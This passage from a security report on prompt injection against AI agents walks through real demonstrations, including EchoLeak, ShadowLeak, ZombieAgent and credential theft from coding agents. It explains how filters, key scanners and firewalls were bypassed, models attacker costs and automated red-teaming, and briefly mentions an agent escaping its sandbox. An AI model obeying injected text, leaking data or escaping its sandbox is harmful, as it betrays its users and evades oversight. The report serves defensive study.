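By this stage the assistant has lost most of its usefulness. The firm would do better to narrow the permissions than to remove them. It could exclude payroll from the shared search, let the assistant write freely to colleagues but not to strangers, and restrict payments to bank accounts already on file. These limits would remove most of the attacker's options while still letting the assistant do most of the manager's routine work.

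### What containment achieves and what it costs

Guides to containment rarely include measurements. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Nandy, 2026) provides some, from tests of 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. The agents had protective instructions in their prompts, but about four of the six could still be made to exceed their role in at least one way. Injections through tool outputs succeeded in 43% of attempts.

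Nandy then added four defenses outside the prompts, and the overall attack success rate fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Signing messages and tracking their origin cut injections between agents by 91%. Cleaning the text that enters and leaves each agent cut indirect injections by 78%. A monitor for unusual communication caught 84% of attempted cascade attacks through the agent in charge. Giving each agent only the tools for its role eliminated privilege escalation.

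Only the limit on tools reduced its target to zero. An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, whereas a filter has to recognize each attack. At the remaining 4.2% success rate, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. The percentages also don't measure how much legitimate work the defenses blocked.

A sandbox limits what a compromised agent can access, but McKerchar points out that it doesn't protect against misuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its job. An agent that legitimately holds secrets and has Internet access can leak them from inside a sandbox. Restricting the agent to a list of approved addresses can break the trifecta completely, but someone has to maintain the list, and an agent that can't visit new sites is of little use for research.

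Human approval is more flexible but slower. McKerchar estimates a delay of seconds to minutes per action, and warns that people who receive too many requests start approving them without looking. The usual answer is to let frequent, harmless actions through and require approval only for rare, irreversible ones. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the proposed effect and the destination, because the name of a familiar service reveals little. "Send payroll.xlsx to an address outside the company?" would probably have helped the office manager much more than "Send email?"

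A more ambitious approach separates untrusted data from control of the agent. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern, one model plans the work and calls the tools without reading outside text, while a second model reads outside text but has no tools. In CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, the model proposes actions and a conventional program executes them only if its fixed rules allow it. This is close to what Hardy wanted, since the decision no longer depends on a deputy that outsiders can confuse. In 2026, McKerchar found no mainstream harness that had adopted either design. Both also fit some jobs badly, such as following the setup steps on a web page, where the user wants the agent to follow untrusted instructions.

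Ordinary software rules can achieve some of the same separation. OpenAI describes a coding agent that reads a malicious instruction to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The agent may obey, but the code repository rejects both changes, and the agent can only propose a fix, not merge it. The attack wastes some time but never reaches the finished product.

### When several agents share a sandbox

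All of this assumes that the boundary surrounds only one agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a coding team of six agents that shared a sandbox. They removed the file and command tools from the agent they infected and left it only direct messages, so the mind virus could initially spread only by persuading the other agents. A real attacker would not have to give up those tools.

An attacker who compromises one agent has effectively compromised all the agents that run under the same account, if that account can change the files that direct them. The attacker can add lines to the other agents' memory and instruction files and read any credentials stored there. Text added to a memory file still has to influence the model that loads it. A change to a shared script doesn't have to influence a model, because the other agents will run the script as part of their normal work.

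Separate sandboxes remove this shortcut only if the agents share nothing important. Agents that share a database or memory store can still pick up a payload from it, and if agents share a password, an attacker can get the access it grants by compromising any one of them.

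## Recorded compromises of single agents

Since 2025, security researchers have taken over agents made by Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub using little more than an email, a shared file or a comment on a software project. They mostly attacked accounts and projects they had set up themselves. Criminals have started to try the same attacks, but there is little public evidence of what, if anything, they have stolen this way.

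### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using material from their mailboxes, files, internal websites and Teams chats. In early 2025 it could reach only resources inside the organization, so it had no obvious way to send anything out. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at the security company Aim still got data out of it with a single email.

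The email first had to get past Microsoft's classifier for catching prompt injections. The researchers addressed the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let them through. Copilot then had to retrieve the email, which it would do only if the user asked about something similar, so the researchers wrote one long email covering many routine personnel topics and repeated the instructions in each section.

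The instructions told Copilot to put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed an alternative way of writing them. The user's browser then tried to load the image. Microsoft had restricted which sites the browser could load images from, but one permitted Teams address would fetch content from any server, including the attacker's. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the user only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question, without clicking on anything.

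An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files it had retrieved. But this was a demonstration, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Aim reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished patching it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, calls it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, which is true only in the sense that companies were using the product.

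### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report. If the user connects a Gmail account, the agent can read private mail and open web pages in the same session. In *ShadowLeak*, the security company Radware describes how its researchers exploited this in June 2025 with an email that appeared to be about a corporate restructuring. The email could hide its instructions from the user, as in the office example. When the user asked the agent to research the day's mail, it found an employee's name and address in another message and opened a URL that contained both.

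The researchers needed several attempts. The agent recognized a direct request for the data as malicious, and it also refused when they disguised the request as the user's own. They then asked the agent what tools it had and studied the reasoning it displayed. Naming the browsing tool and telling the agent to retry sometimes worked. Finally, they had the agent encode the personal data, supposedly to keep it secure, which hid it from the checks on outgoing requests. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests but doesn't say how many it ran.

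The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer could not have spotted them on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August and acknowledged it on September 3.

One of OpenAI's defenses was to stop ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it could no longer add stolen data to them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this that the company had found by September 26. The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening the matching addresses in order, without altering any of them.

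ZombieAgent could also persist. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used a connected account, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and a connected account afterward. The researchers had the user share a file containing instructions that made ChatGPT save two rules to its memory. One rule was to carry out the instructions in the attacker's email before answering any message, and the other was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. In another test, the researchers changed a stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave harmful advice. They also built a version that collected the victim's contacts so the attacker's server could email them, much like the Gemini attack that *Invitation Is All You Need!* outlined.

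These were demonstrations too. OpenAI fixed ZombieAgent on December 16, 2025, almost three months after the first report. The fix restricted the agent from opening links from emails, with some exceptions, according to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*. Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026), a monthly digest from a security company, lists a July 2026 demonstration that used the same letter-by-letter method to extract stored memories from Anthropic's Claude.

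### Credentials taken from three coding agents

Projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, can start an AI agent automatically when someone reports a bug or proposes a change. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed that an attacker could use such a report or proposal to steal a project's credentials. The attack, "Comment and Control", worked on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

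All three agents could run commands on a machine that also held access keys. The attack instructions reached Claude through the title of a proposed change, and Gemini through the title and comments of a bug report. For Copilot, Guan put them in a comment that GitHub hides when it displays the page. A project member also had to assign the report to Copilot.

The agents then published the keys on GitHub, where the attacker could collect them without running a server. Claude, for example, presented them as a security finding. The stolen credentials included an Anthropic key, a Google key and several GitHub tokens.

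ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a repost of Guan's own account, describes how Guan got past all three extra safeguards that GitHub had added to Copilot. The first removed keys from the environment of the agent's commands, but those commands could still read the keys of other programs on the machine. The second scanned outgoing code for keys but didn't recognize them once the agent had encoded them. The third was a firewall, which had to allow traffic to GitHub, and the agent sent the keys there.

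The attack was a demonstration. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets from changes that outsiders propose from their own copies of the code. Some projects loosen this setting, and only those are exposed to the attack through such changes.

Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid Guan $100 and said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It also blocked the one command the attack had used, but Guan replied that a different command gives the same result. Google paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the agent's prompt. GitHub first closed the report, then reopened it, paid $500 and called the problem a known architectural limitation. None of these responses removed the agent's access to the keys.

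Guan describes the three attacks as one pattern, which is fair, but each agent needed its own text and its own route.

### Security tools that attack their owners

An agent that tests other people's systems has to read whatever a hostile server sends back. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, studied this problem in CAI, a framework for building such agents that Mayoral-Vilches helped create. CAI's agents can run commands on the tester's machine. The researchers set up a malicious web server and told a CAI agent to examine it. The server's page presented an attack command as evidence of a security hole, so running it looked like part of the agent's job.

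In the main example, the command would have opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. Within 20 seconds of first contacting the server, the agent prepared to run it, and the researchers stopped the agent before it ran the command. In another example, they let the agent send its settings, including an access key, to the server.

The paper reports "100% exploitation success rates across 14 attack variants", where 100% means that every variant worked at least once. The researchers tried each variant 10 times, and 128 of the 140 attempts (91.4%) succeeded. Instructions hidden in code comments had the lowest success rate, at 7 in 10. Only one category succeeded on every attempt, but it had 20 attempts, and an attack with a true success rate of 86% would succeed on all 20 about 5% of the time. All 140 attempts targeted the same framework, so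 they are weak evidence about security agents in general.

The researchers then added a sandbox and several filters, and none of the 140 attacks got through. Some of these filters look for phrases and command patterns that the test attacks used, so an attacker who rewrote the payload might do much better, as Nasr and colleagues found with other defenses.

In July 2026, researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated a similar attack on widely used coding agents and called it "Friendly Fire". They hid instructions in the documentation and source files of a modified copy of geopy, a popular Python library. When they asked Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to check the library for security problems, the agents ran the attacker's program. Both agents were in modes that let them act without asking about every step. Cyber Security News' *Cyber AI Agents Like Claude Code, GPT-5.5 Can Be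 Hijacked* (2026) lists the affected models as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

The program ran on the user's machine with no sandbox. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the researchers advise never giving untrusted code to an agent that can run commands and has access to keys. Following this advice would prevent teams from using such agents to check untrusted code, even if they adopted them for that purpose.

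This kind of attack can also work on agents that aren't looking for security holes. A few weeks earlier, Mozilla's 0DIN team had Claude Code set up a project that contained no obviously malicious code. While following the routine setup steps, Claude Code downloaded and ran a program that opened a reverse shell, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

### The four reports of July 2026

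*Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (The Next Web, 2026) covers four pieces of research from July 2026. Only two involved taking control of a running agent.

One case involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, which can read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold Security found that another browser extension could forge a click and start any of nine built-in tasks. The attacker didn't need to inject any text but couldn't choose the instructions, and the victim had to have the malicious extension installed. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but if they had switched on "Act without asking", the agent would read the private data without any visible prompt.

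This demonstration showed a gap in an earlier fix. In May, after a flaw called ClaudeBleed, Anthropic had limited outside extensions to a fixed set of tasks, but The Hacker News (2026) reports that the gap remained eight versions later. Anthropic acknowledged the new report and was tracking it as part of a broader issue, according to OffSeq (2026), a vulnerability database.

In the other takeover, researchers connected an agent to a test inbox and sent it emails from an account they controlled. The emails passed the normal spam filters, and in more than half of cases the agent saved the attacker's instructions to its long-term memory without telling the user. This gave the attacker influence over later sessions, as with ZombieAgent, but the user didn't have to share a file.

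The third team poisoned a model before anyone had built an agent with it. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep needed about an hour, less than £75 and ten training examples to make it write code with a hidden security hole. For the fourth report, PromptArmor surveyed the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services. Of 2,517 connectors, 931 changed within six weeks. Dropbox's grew from 8 tools to 24, including four that can destroy data. A user who approved the connector early on may therefore have given an agent more power than they realized.

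### Attacks through configuration files

Also in July, Adversa AI's digest covered an attack on Kiro, Amazon's AI programming environment. Researchers at the security company Intezer put text one pixel high on a web page. When Kiro read the page, it rewrote its own configuration file and started an attacker-controlled MCP server that ran with the developer's privileges. Amazon fixed the flaw in a new version.

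Some attackers can supply an agent's instruction file themselves instead of rewriting an existing one. Many coding agents load a persistent instruction file called AGENTS.md from the project they are working on. Fadilpašić reported in *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (October 2026) that agents will read anything in this file. Google Cloud points out that an instruction file can be dangerous without containing attack code, because it can tell the agent which tools to trust and which warnings to ignore. Programmers often copy such files from one project to another.

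### What each attack reached

The table compares the deepest layer of access the attacker gained in each of the main demonstrations. The last column lists what the attacker needed besides a working payload or forged click.

| Attack | Deepest access | What else the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Private data | A user's question that led Copilot to the email |
| ShadowLeak | Private data | A user's request to research the inbox |
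| ZombieAgent | Private data and memory | For persistence, a user who shared a file |
| Comment and Control | Stored credentials | Loose project settings or, for Copilot, a member who assigned the report |
| Attack on CAI | The tester's machine | A tester who examined the hostile server |
| Friendly Fire | The user's machine | An automatic mode and no sandbox |
| Claude for Chrome | Private data | A malicious extension, and the user's approval in the default mode |
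| Kiro | The developer's machine | An agent that read the poisoned page |

None of these attacks needed a second agent, which suggests that compromising one is often enough, at least for theft. Attackers gained the most from the agents that ran commands. Attackers who compromised the email assistants got private data but not control of the user's computer.

Most of the vendors' fixes were narrow, blocking a type of link, one command or one order of operations. ZombieAgent shows the weakness of this approach, since the same researchers needed only weeks to get around the previous fix. A narrow fix still helps, because it breaks existing payloads and makes attackers do more work.

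### Attempts on real users

The clearest malicious campaign used ClawdHub, a marketplace for agent "skills", which are packages of instructions that add new abilities. On February 1, 2026, Levi found nine trojanized skills there, all from one publisher, with about 6,880 downloads in total. They exploited no software flaw and relied on agents following the instructions in a skill. Levi believes this was the first documented supply-chain attack built to compromise agents through their context. The download total doesn't measure how many agents were compromised, and one user may have downloaded several of the nine skills.

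*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) described criminals developing tools for this kind of attack. Both show that criminals are interested, but the existence of hidden text and tools doesn't show that any agent has made a payment.

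Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data from the machines they ran on. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the prompts were part of the company's anti-abuse measures and that the company said in December it would stop sending them. Alibaba may only have wanted to identify unwanted visitors, but an agent that complied would still have given its user's data to an outsider.

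Two studies come closer to showing what criminals could achieve. In June 2026, the security company Tenet planted fake bug reports that told coding agents to run a harmless test program. Agents at more than 100 companies ran it, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. Tenet had identified 2,388 organizations exposed through Sentry, a service that collects software errors, so at least 4% of them would have run a real attacker's code. The share could be much higher if Tenet tested only some of them.

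The second study found references to unclaimed resources in the documentation that 120 websites provide for AI agents. Anyone who claimed one could use it to distribute malware. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that agents inside corporate networks had followed such references and installed the code. These results are more worrying than most demonstrations because the companies had set up the agents for their own work, and the researchers didn't choose the settings.

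### Why there is so little confirmed harm

Demonstrations still far outnumber confirmed thefts. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* collects many flaws that one researcher disclosed in August 2025 alone. The Adversa AI digest for July 2026 lists 13 attack techniques and vulnerabilities but only two incidents, and neither involved an outsider taking over someone's agent. One was the Kiro flaw. In the other, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

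The digest is a selection of reading for security teams, so its numbers are only a rough guide. Public reports are also skewed towards demonstrations. Security companies have a strong incentive to publish successful ones, since many sell protection against such attacks, while a company that loses data may not know that an agent was involved. ShadowLeak, for example, would have left no trace on the victim's network, and the theft might have looked like normal use of the mailbox.

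However, some of the gap is probably real. Ordinary phishing still works, and criminals who already make money from it have little reason to switch.

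## What it costs to build a payload for a chosen goal

An attacker has to find text that works and then get it in front of victims. The search can take thousands of failed attempts, but the attacker can make most of them in private, against their own account or a copy of the agent. Sending the finished payload costs about as much as sending an email, so the cost per victim depends heavily on how many victims the same payload works on.

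### Fixed cost and cost per use

Suppose each attempt to find a payload succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent. The attacker then needs 1/p attempts on average. If each attempt costs a, the search costs a/p, and adding any preparation gives the fixed cost F. The attacker then sends the payload to N targets at a cost of c each, and it succeeds against a share s of them. Each compromised agent costs

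(F/N + c) / s

One cent is a reasonable estimate for *a*, the cost per attempt. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which describes an automated attacker called PIMiner, estimates that 10,000 queries to a model such as GPT-5 can cost more than $100. If *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is 10%, the attacker needs ten attempts on average and spends ten cents. If *p* is 0.05%, the average is 2,000 attempts and $20. In both cases, the chance that all of those attempts fail is more than one in three. At the lower rate, the attacker needs about 6,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

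A 200-fold fall in the success rate costs this attacker an extra $19.90. Spread over 10,000 targets, the full $20 comes to a fifth of a cent each, which would deter nobody. Real searches can cost much more, mainly because attempts are not independent.

### Why attempts are not independent

Failures tend to cluster in particular test cases. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, trained a small language model to write injections and tested it on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Single injections succeeded 18.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed in 87% of test cases, but the real figure was 45%. Some cases were easy and others nearly impossible, so trying again mostly helps with the easy ones.

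Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 is a more extreme example. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) started with a standard injection from the benchmark, which broke 4 of 97 scenarios on the first attempt. Its automated attacker made up to 529 attempts per scenario and raised the total to only 6. If every attempt had the same 4% chance of success, 100 attempts per scenario would break nearly all of them. At a cent each, the roughly 48,000 further attempts cost about $240 for each of the two additional scenarios.

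An attacker can also use failed attempts to improve later ones. OpenAI compared an attacker that refined its attack over a series of queries with one that used the same number of queries for independent attempts. Refining worked better, especially when the number of queries was large.

### What human attackers achieve

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan held with AI developers and two government institutes. Each of the contest's 41 scenarios gave contestants one place to insert text, such as an email, a code file or a web page. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a specific harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing the attack.

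The 464 contestants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. That is one success in 31 attempts, or $4.63 of prize money per success. The success rate varied widely by model. Attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (about one in 12) and 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (about one in 200). In 24 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, nobody found an attack that worked on Opus.

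The prize money averaged $86 per contestant, which understates the cost of the labor because 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. An attacker would have to be as good as those 50 people or hire someone who is.

On the other hand, the contest made attacks easier than they would be elsewhere. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and the organizers had asked vendors to turn off their extra filters. Successful attacks also didn't always work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded. An attacker would have to test a payload several times to learn its success rate.

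Nasr and colleagues ran their own contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the participants broke all 29 scenarios that the team had also attacked with an automated search, which broke 69% of them. But the best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%, so much of the human advantage came from having many people try.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier, broader Gray Swan contest. Contestants there could play a malicious user, for example by getting an assistant to disclose another patient's medical records, so the results are a weaker guide to how hard it is to write instructions that work when hidden in outside text. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the newer contest has run several more times, and Gray Swan has added a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses. The bounty's results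 should be closer to what a real attacker would face.

### What automated attackers need

Automated attackers replace most of the expert labor with computing. A white-box search uses the model's internal values to find small changes to the text that make the desired output more likely. It needs the model's weights, so outsiders can run it directly only on open models. It also needs many queries. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known version, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a 20-token string. They consider such methods unreliable and used one against only one defense, where it succeeded 96% of the time.

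An evolutionary search can work from the model's visible outputs. One language model rewrites the most promising attacks, a second scores the results, and the best go into the next round. Papadopoulos and colleagues also used evolution to develop mind viruses. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per scenario but rarely needed that many. Their search broke every scenario on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries to the first success. On GPT-5 Mini it broke 75%, with a median of 58 queries in the scenarios it broke. At a cent per query, either median comes to less than a dollar, although the attacker also has to pay for the models that rewrite and score the attacks.

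PIMiner builds a library of attack strategies in advance. *Agent Against Agent* reports that building the library cost about $20 in fees, plus roughly $115 of model use that a subscription covered.

Reinforcement learning trains the attacking model by rewarding it for injections that work and adjusting its weights so that it writes more like them. Training takes most of the effort, but the attacker doesn't have to repeat it for each payload. *AutoDojo* (2026) trained one such attacker, PISmith, on PISmith's published schedule, which uses 44,800 injections (280 scenarios, 16 injections for each, ten passes). AutoDojo's own search needs no training and was still the strongest attack against eight defenses.

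This kind of training fails if the attacker never succeeds, because the attacker then has nothing to learn from. When Yin and colleagues trained PISmith directly against GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, its success rate stayed at zero. They solved this by training it first on an easier model, GPT-5 Nano, then on Luna and finally on Terra. The resulting attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of test cases against Luna and 45% against Terra. The first model has to be chosen well. When they started with the older GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-5 Nano and then trained on Luna, the success rate on Luna was 1.4% rather than 87.5%.

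A small budget may not be enough to find a working payload. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a random search with a budget of $25 and five queries for each of ten tasks. The search failed in all 50 attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and all 50 on GPT-5.4. This is weak evidence of safety, since an attack with a true success rate of 5% would fail 50 times in a row about 8% of the time.

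Damianakis and Psounis compared several automated attackers on the same hardware. The table shows three of them attacking Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. Each had the same limit on total compute, including preparation.

| Attacker | Preparation (GPU-hours) | GPU-seconds per attempt | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIMiner | About 2 | 14.4 | 32 | 57.3% |
| Attacker from Yin and colleagues | At least 78 | 1.8 | 41 | 84.1% |
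| AutoPI, refining a known injection | None | 0.6 | 601 | 68.2% |

The attacker trained by reinforcement learning did best. The 78 GPU-hours are an estimate and don't include what Yin and colleagues paid for access to OpenAI's models, which they don't report. But a small criminal group could afford even several times this amount.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's GPT-Red needed far more compute. OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and trained it through self-play, in which an attacker and a group of defending models improve together. Each round has five steps:

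1. The training system picks a defender, a task for it to do, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a key to an outside server.
2. GPT-Red writes an attack. It may change only one tool result or some unprivileged files, but it can test drafts on the defender before it submits a final version.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't control.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing the task.
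5. Both models update their weights.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies. OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses.

Training GPT-Red took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent OpenAI production model. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run, but gives no figure in dollars or GPU-hours. It keeps GPT-Red internal, so criminals would have to train something similar themselves.

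In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red had an 84% success rate attacking GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers, in a copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' contest. Part of this gap came from being able to test drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI adds that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every way, since they may find kinds of attack that it would not try.

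GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practiced on a simulation first, so failed attempts there would not have alerted the machine's operator. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which is how the Sol version reached its 0.05% failure rate on direct injections. On its hardest benchmark for direct injection, OpenAI found that Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. In the contest scenarios, which use indirect injection, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts worked on GPT-5.6. None of the human attacks from the 2025 contest worked, although the grader counted one as a success by mistake.

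However, some attackers could need far fewer than the 2,000 attempts that a 0.05% failure rate implies. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half, along with some types of task, for testing. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of attacks in these harder tests. An attacker who already had payloads this strong would need between two and nine attempts on average.

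### How the goal changes the price

Harmless goals are the easiest to build a payload for. One of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, StruQ, is designed to stop an attacker from making a model print a fixed phrase. Their attack succeeded in every case they tried. A payload that asks for something seriously harmful may also have to overcome the model's training to refuse.

A longer chain of actions gives the attack more chances to fail. If an agent has an 80% chance of following the attacker at each step, it completes a one-step goal 80% of the time but a ten-step goal 11% of the time. The average number of attempts needed for one success rises from just over one to about nine. Attacks with long goals are also harder to find, because the attacker may learn only at the end whether an attempt worked. In December 2025, OpenAI gave this as one reason for using reinforcement learning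 to search for attacks. It reported attacks that steered an agent through tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated attackers had only made an agent output a particular phrase or make a single tool call.

An attack that must also stay hidden takes even more attempts. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the checks on its final answer. For Claude Opus 4.5, about a quarter did. Hiding the attack therefore roughly doubled the number of attempts needed on Gemini and quadrupled it on Opus. An attacker who only needs to steal a password once may not care if the agent mentions the theft afterward, but one who wants to keep control of the agent would.

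Attack success also depends on the setting. Within ten attempts, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 91.4% of cases in a simulated Slack workspace, but only 17.7% in a suite of office tasks. In the contest, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents using general tools and 2.5% of the time against coding agents. They suspect that the coding scenarios, which they built from real transcripts, looked more like the models' safety training.

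Extra effort by the attacker helps most on hard goals. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 ten data theft tasks against a coding agent. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-Red kept finding attacks after GPT-5.5 stalled.

The contest organizers chose only harmful actions that fit the agent's task, such as marking an urgent email as read while sorting the inbox. An action that looks out of place would probably be harder to trigger, but the organizers left that comparison for later. Some goals may be impossible to reach because the agent couldn't complete them even if its own user asked.

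### Training against attackers who adapt

Training a model on a fixed collection of attacks does little to increase the effort an attacker needs. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign, a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections, succeeded 2% of the time in its original test, but the search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in 96% of scenarios. It took a median of 37 queries to first succeed, compared with 14 for the ordinary Llama model, so the training made a successful search less than three times as long.

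Filters and protective prompts added little more to the cost of an attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries rose from 13 with no defense to between 14 and 46, depending on the defense. The search still broke 71% of scenarios against PIGuard, the most effective filter. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%, while adding only 33 cents to the attacker's cost.

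Nasr and colleagues argue that training gives real robustness only if it searches for new attacks as the model improves, and then only against the kinds of attack it searches for. GPT-Red was designed to search this way, and Nasr co-wrote OpenAI's paper about it. Nasr and colleagues' results on older defenses are therefore no reason to dismiss OpenAI's gains, but they raise the question of which attacks the training missed.

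Some evidence suggests that gaps in training can leave a model easier to attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on automatically generated attacks that mostly followed two templates. Afterwards, an unfamiliar family of attacks succeeded 30.7% of the time, up from 25.7%. They also cite a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood 150 attempts by a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was limited to one particular technique. The general attacker could have used that technique too but hadn't exploited it fully, so even a thorough search can overestimate the effort an attack requires.

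Results on newer models suggest that training has made simple attacks useless, but that strong ones still don't require large resources. GPT-6 Astra failed 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's own test, which implies about 480 attempts per successful attack if the attempts were independent. On the related GPT-6 Luna, a standard injection and an untrained attacker never succeeded, but an attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained on GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. They didn't test Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol, so their result doesn't contradict OpenAI's numbers, but it shows that someone with modest resources can still attack some of the models OpenAI has released since it began this training.

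A trained attacker can also remain effective after the target model is updated. Yin and colleagues trained their attacker further on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate within ten attempts from 35.5% to 82.3%. Meta then released Muse Spark 1.3 and reported better resistance to prompt injection. Without more training, the same attacker still succeeded against the new version in 73.9% of cases.

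## Why a payload made for one model may work on another

An attacker who can't query a target model, or who doesn't want its developer to notice thousands of failed attempts, can build a payload on a different model and hope it transfers. Transfer also affects whether a worm can spread. The worm in the earlier example died out, with R at 0.8, because its payload worked only on the model that 40% of agents used. If it had also worked on the other models one-sixth as often, R would have been back at 1.

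### What counts as transfer

The transfer rate from model A to model B is the success rate on B of payloads that succeeded on A:

T(A→B) = (payloads that succeed on both A and B) / (payloads that succeed on A)

Suppose an attacker builds 100 payloads on model A, where 40 of them work, and then tries all 100 on models B and C. The plain success rate on B is calculated over all 100 payloads, including the 60 that failed on A.

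| | Of the 40 that worked on A | Of the 60 that failed on A | Of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on B | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| Worked on C | 10 | 14 | 24 |

The plain success rate is 24% on both B and C, but the transfer rate (the share of payloads that worked on A and also work on the other model) is 50% for B and only 25% for C. Payloads that had failed on A worked on C almost as often (23%). C is fairly easy to attack, and the attacker learned almost nothing from testing on A about which payloads would work on C.

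Transfer here means that the same text works on both models. The attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on GPT-5.6 Terra also succeeded against GPT-6 Luna, but it could write new injections for each target, so its success doesn't show this kind of transfer.

Most research on transfer is about jailbreaks, where the user asks for something harmful. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) gives an example of a jailbreak built for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that also worked on a model less than 1/500 of its size. Injections often ask for something ordinary, such as sending a file, so explanations based on model refusals may not fully apply to them.

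### Optimized suffixes

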